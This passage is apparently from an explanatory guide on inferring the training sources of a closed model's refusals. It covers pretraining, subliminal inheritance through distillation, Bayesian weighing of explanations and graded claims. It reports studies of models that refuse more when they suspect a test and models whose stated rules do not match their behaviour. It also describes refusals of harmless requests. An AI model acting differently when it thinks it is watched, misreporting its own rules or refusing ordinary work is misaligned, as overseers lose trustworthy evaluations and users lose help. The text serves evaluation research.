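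A model may have learned its refusals from ChatGPT's, since the web is full of them, as xAI argued when Grok cited OpenAI's policy. LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its pretraining data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and it sometimes responded that it didn't understand the request or know how to do it. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. The base and chat versions of the Qwen and Gemma models seemed to use the same internal signal for refusing, but LLaMA 1's signal matched Vicuna's much less closely. This suggests that later base models learned from ChatGPT's text to refuse more like a chat assistant. But LLaMA 1 was the only older model in the experiment, and it was also less capable, which could explain some of the difference.

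Base models' refusal rates also depend on how a request is presented. In a follow-up check, one of the researchers found that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format, but all of them when the text introduced a helpful and polite assistant. In the test by Qi and colleagues, the base version of Llama 2 refused at most about 31% of requests, since it gave harmful responses to the rest. The 48% is therefore not a general rate for base models.

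Developers also make deliberate safety decisions during "pretraining". Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and Alibaba included instruction examples and model-written text in the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen version in the experiment. A developer can therefore shape refusals before what it calls safety training begins.

Outsiders can't query a closed model's base version, but they can compare models from different companies. Developers pretrain on much of the same web text, so a refusal that comes from that text should appear in many companies' models. If only one company's models refuse a topic, that company's own choices are a better explanation. Pretraining is also a more plausible cause when models refuse requests that people commonly refuse, such as help with a violent crime, than when they refuse harmless protein design.

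### Inheritance through harmless text

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up some of that model's tendency to refuse, even if none of the answers is a refusal or concerns anything harmful. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teacher models' tendency to refuse by five different amounts. They collected each teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless requests, trained students on those answers alone, and tested the students on 100 harmful requests. Control students learned from the unaltered teachers.

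The researchers measured inheritance as

τ = (change in the student's unsafe rate) / (change in the teacher's unsafe rate),

so that 0 means no inheritance and 1 means complete inheritance. In the strongest case for Qwen2.5, the teacher's rate of unsafe responses rose from 4% to 92%, while the student's was 60%, compared with 6% for the control student. This gives τ = 54/88, or 0.61. The Llama 2 students inherited almost nothing from mild changes, but 25–32% of the two largest ones.

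All the requests and answers in the training data looked harmless, so neither a developer's filter nor an outsider reading the data would have found the cause. Inheritance is therefore hard to rule out for any model trained on synthetic text. OpenAI names three earlier GPT models as sources of such text for GPT-6 Astra, so some of Astra's caution could have come from those models' ordinary answers.

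König and colleagues weakened the teacher's refusals, so their experiment does not show whether a teacher's *extra* caution passes to its students in the same way. They also tested only students from the teacher's own model family, and earlier work suggests that the effect may fail between unrelated models. They did not check whether a random change to the teacher would also have made its students less safe. With the largest change, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were broken text, so general damage to the model may account for some of that result.

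For a closed model, the best sign of inheritance is still sharing unusual refusals with a suspected teacher. The results from Chang and colleagues complicate this, because two models built on the same base model may refuse the same requests without either having learned from the other. From a model's responses to 50 of their requests, Chang and colleagues could identify its pretraining run among 75 with 98% accuracy. Shared refusals between two versions of GPT or Claude are therefore weaker evidence of inheritance than shared refusals between models from different companies.

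### Whether the model recognizes a test

A refusal map consists largely of requests that look like test items. If a model recognizes this and becomes more careful, the map will overstate how much it refuses in ordinary use, and the investigator may attribute the extra refusals to the wrong training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced behavioral evaluations of current models.

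*EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion. The ability is well documented. In an earlier benchmark that *EvalDetectBench* describes, the best of nine leading models scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Only the tendency can distort a refusal map, and it's much harder to measure.

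Researchers usually look for signs that a model suspects a test in its written reasoning. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it suspected a test of its safety. Some of this gap arises because the most blatant requests both look like safety tests and get refused. Weighting each request equally shrinks the gap between no mention and a suspected safety test from 45 percentage points to 35. The researchers had also picked the 55 requests that most often made the model mention a test.

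*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026), a broader study from Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, found a smaller effect. In 3–6% of responses on safety tests, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and it refused 3–18 percentage points more often in those responses. Even at the upper end of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (0.06 × 18). Recognizing a test without saying so could add to the effect.

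When a model writes that it is being tested, this may also be more a marker of refusal than a cause of it. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found the neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity differed most when its reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their usual level. The mentions almost disappeared and refusals became less common. But refusals also fell in responses that contained no such mention, and the loss of the mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half of the fall came from components of these neurons that contribute directly to refusing. A model can therefore mention tests and refuse in the same responses partly because the same neurons contribute to both.

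Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, changed the context of 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 open models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% with no added statement, 13.2% with a statement that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% with a statement that the situation was real. If models were careful only during tests, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance, so both statements may just make a request seem more serious. The size of the effect also depended on how compliance was judged. Phrase matching put it at 17.9% without a statement and 17.4% with the one about a grader, which would have hidden nearly all of the drop.

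Because Olmo's data are public, Bharadwaj and Kirk could look for the origin of its habit of mentioning a possible test. These mentions were rare at the end of pretraining (about 1.2% of the model's reasoning texts), common during instruction tuning, much rarer after preference training, and about 1.5 times as common at the end of reinforcement learning as at its start. The instruction-tuning responses came from DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of those to safety requests mentioned a possible test. The preferred responses in the preference data came from a Qwen model, and only 8% of those to the same requests mentioned one. Olmo probably learned much of the habit by copying DeepSeek-R1. However, the data sets are labeled for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, and Bharadwaj and Kirk tested 32-billion-parameter versions. Feng and colleagues, using other benchmarks, found that the rate after instruction tuning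 was similar to the rate after preference training, so the drop between those stages is uncertain. Both studies found the rise during reinforcement learning.

Closed models often hide their reasoning, so an outsider may never see such a mention. An investigator can instead make the same request in the style of a benchmark and in the style of an ordinary user. Recognition depends heavily on style. When Nayan and colleagues separated the format of a text from its purpose, one Gemma model's score at detecting tests fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is almost chance. If the refusal rate is the same in both styles, test recognition is unlikely to explain the map. If the rate differs, the investigator should report both figures and rely more on the ordinary style when drawing conclusions about what users will see.

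### A model's own account of its rules

A model can be asked what it refuses and why, but its answers may not match its behavior. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of harm and compared the answers with their behavior. The consistency score is the share of test requests on which a model did what its stated rule predicted, averaged over categories.

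| Model | Categories where it claimed to refuse everything | Categories with no clear rule | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 |

The most consistent model was also the only one that failed to state a clear rule for some categories (29%). An investigator who trusted DeepSeek-V3.1's account would have concluded that its training covered three-quarters of the categories without exception.

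These scores probably make the models' accounts look worse than they are. Most of the test requests were reworded versions of 450 plain ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 66% of the plain requests but only 14% of the reworded ones. An account that describes fairly well how a model treats plain requests would still score badly. Mittal also used DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify the stated rules and describes it as external to the four models, although it is one of them.

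A model's description of its safety policy may not reflect how it was trained. The model can produce a plausible policy from the many that companies have published, whether or not its own training followed one. It may also have learned to answer questions about its rules separately from learning to refuse requests.

Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Richard Weiss got the model to recite a document of about 14,000 tokens on its character and values. In ten further attempts, the only change Weiss saw was one missing parenthetical. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said most of the recited versions were "pretty faithful", though not always accurate. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic published the full text in January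 2026, at more than 35,000 tokens.

The near-identical repetition was good evidence that the model had memorized something, since an invented policy would normally change between attempts. But a model can also memorize a public web page, so it took Askell's confirmation to establish what the text was for. Even a genuine statement of values doesn't show which refusal examples the developer used, or how many. An investigator can use a model's account to find topics worth testing, but shouldn't count it as a second source that confirms what the refusals suggest.

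### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should favor one explanation over another. For explanations H₁, H₂ and so on, and an observation E,

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) · P(E | Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) · P(E | Hⱼ).

Suppose a closed model refuses questions about mixing household cleaners in nearly every wording, but answers similar questions about paint and motor fuel. The investigator considers three explanations: targeted training on questions about cleaners, spill-over from refusals about poison gas, and pretraining. The investigator initially considers spill-over the most likely because it is common. But spill-over should usually affect questions about paint and fuel too, so this pattern would be fairly improbable if spill-over were the cause.

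| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of the observation | Product | Result | Result if spill-over's 0.1 becomes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 75% | 53% |
| Spill-over | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 21% | 44% |
| Pretraining | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 4% | 3% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the 0.1, which the investigator could estimate with a replication test. If the investigator trains ten small models on refusals about poison gas and one shows the pattern, the estimate is 0.1, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.40. Over that range, the probability of targeted training falls from about 90% to 46%. Ten replicas are therefore too few to support the 75%, even before allowing for differences between the small models and the closed one.

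The list of three explanations is also incomplete. Suppose the investigator adds inheritance from an earlier model with a prior of 0.1, scales the other priors down to make room, and thinks inheritance would produce the pattern half the time. The probability of targeted training then falls from 75% to 61%. Bayes' rule divides the probability among only the listed explanations, so omitting plausible ones makes the leading explanation seem more probable than it should.

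### Grading the claims

A report on a closed model should separate the investigator's observations from their inferences and give a probability for each inference. The form below has four levels, each harder to establish than the last. The probabilities are again invented.

| Level | What to state | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed behavior | Refusal rate with its interval, model version, date and route of access | Repeated requests, paraphrases, harmless controls and checked labels | "The model refused 57 of 60 times across 12 paraphrases (adjusted interval 76–99%)." |
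| Likely source | Filter, system prompt or the model's weights | Response codes and comparisons between the app, the API and several system prompts | "The refusals probably come from the weights (90%)." |
| Likely data | What the training examples covered, and how well pretraining, spill-over and inheritance fit instead | Contrast pairs, other companies' models, replication tests and the method's record in blind tests | "If so, the examples probably included questions about household cleaners (75%)." |
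| Likely objective | What the training rewarded | Partial answers, dual-use requests and distinctive published rules | "If so, training probably rewarded refusing over giving safe advice (60%)." |

Each probability in the example assumes that the inference before it is correct, so the investigator has to multiply them. The claim about the data has a probability of 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%. The full claim, that the developer trained the model on questions about household cleaners and rewarded it for refusing them, has a probability of only about 41%, even though each step was more likely than not.
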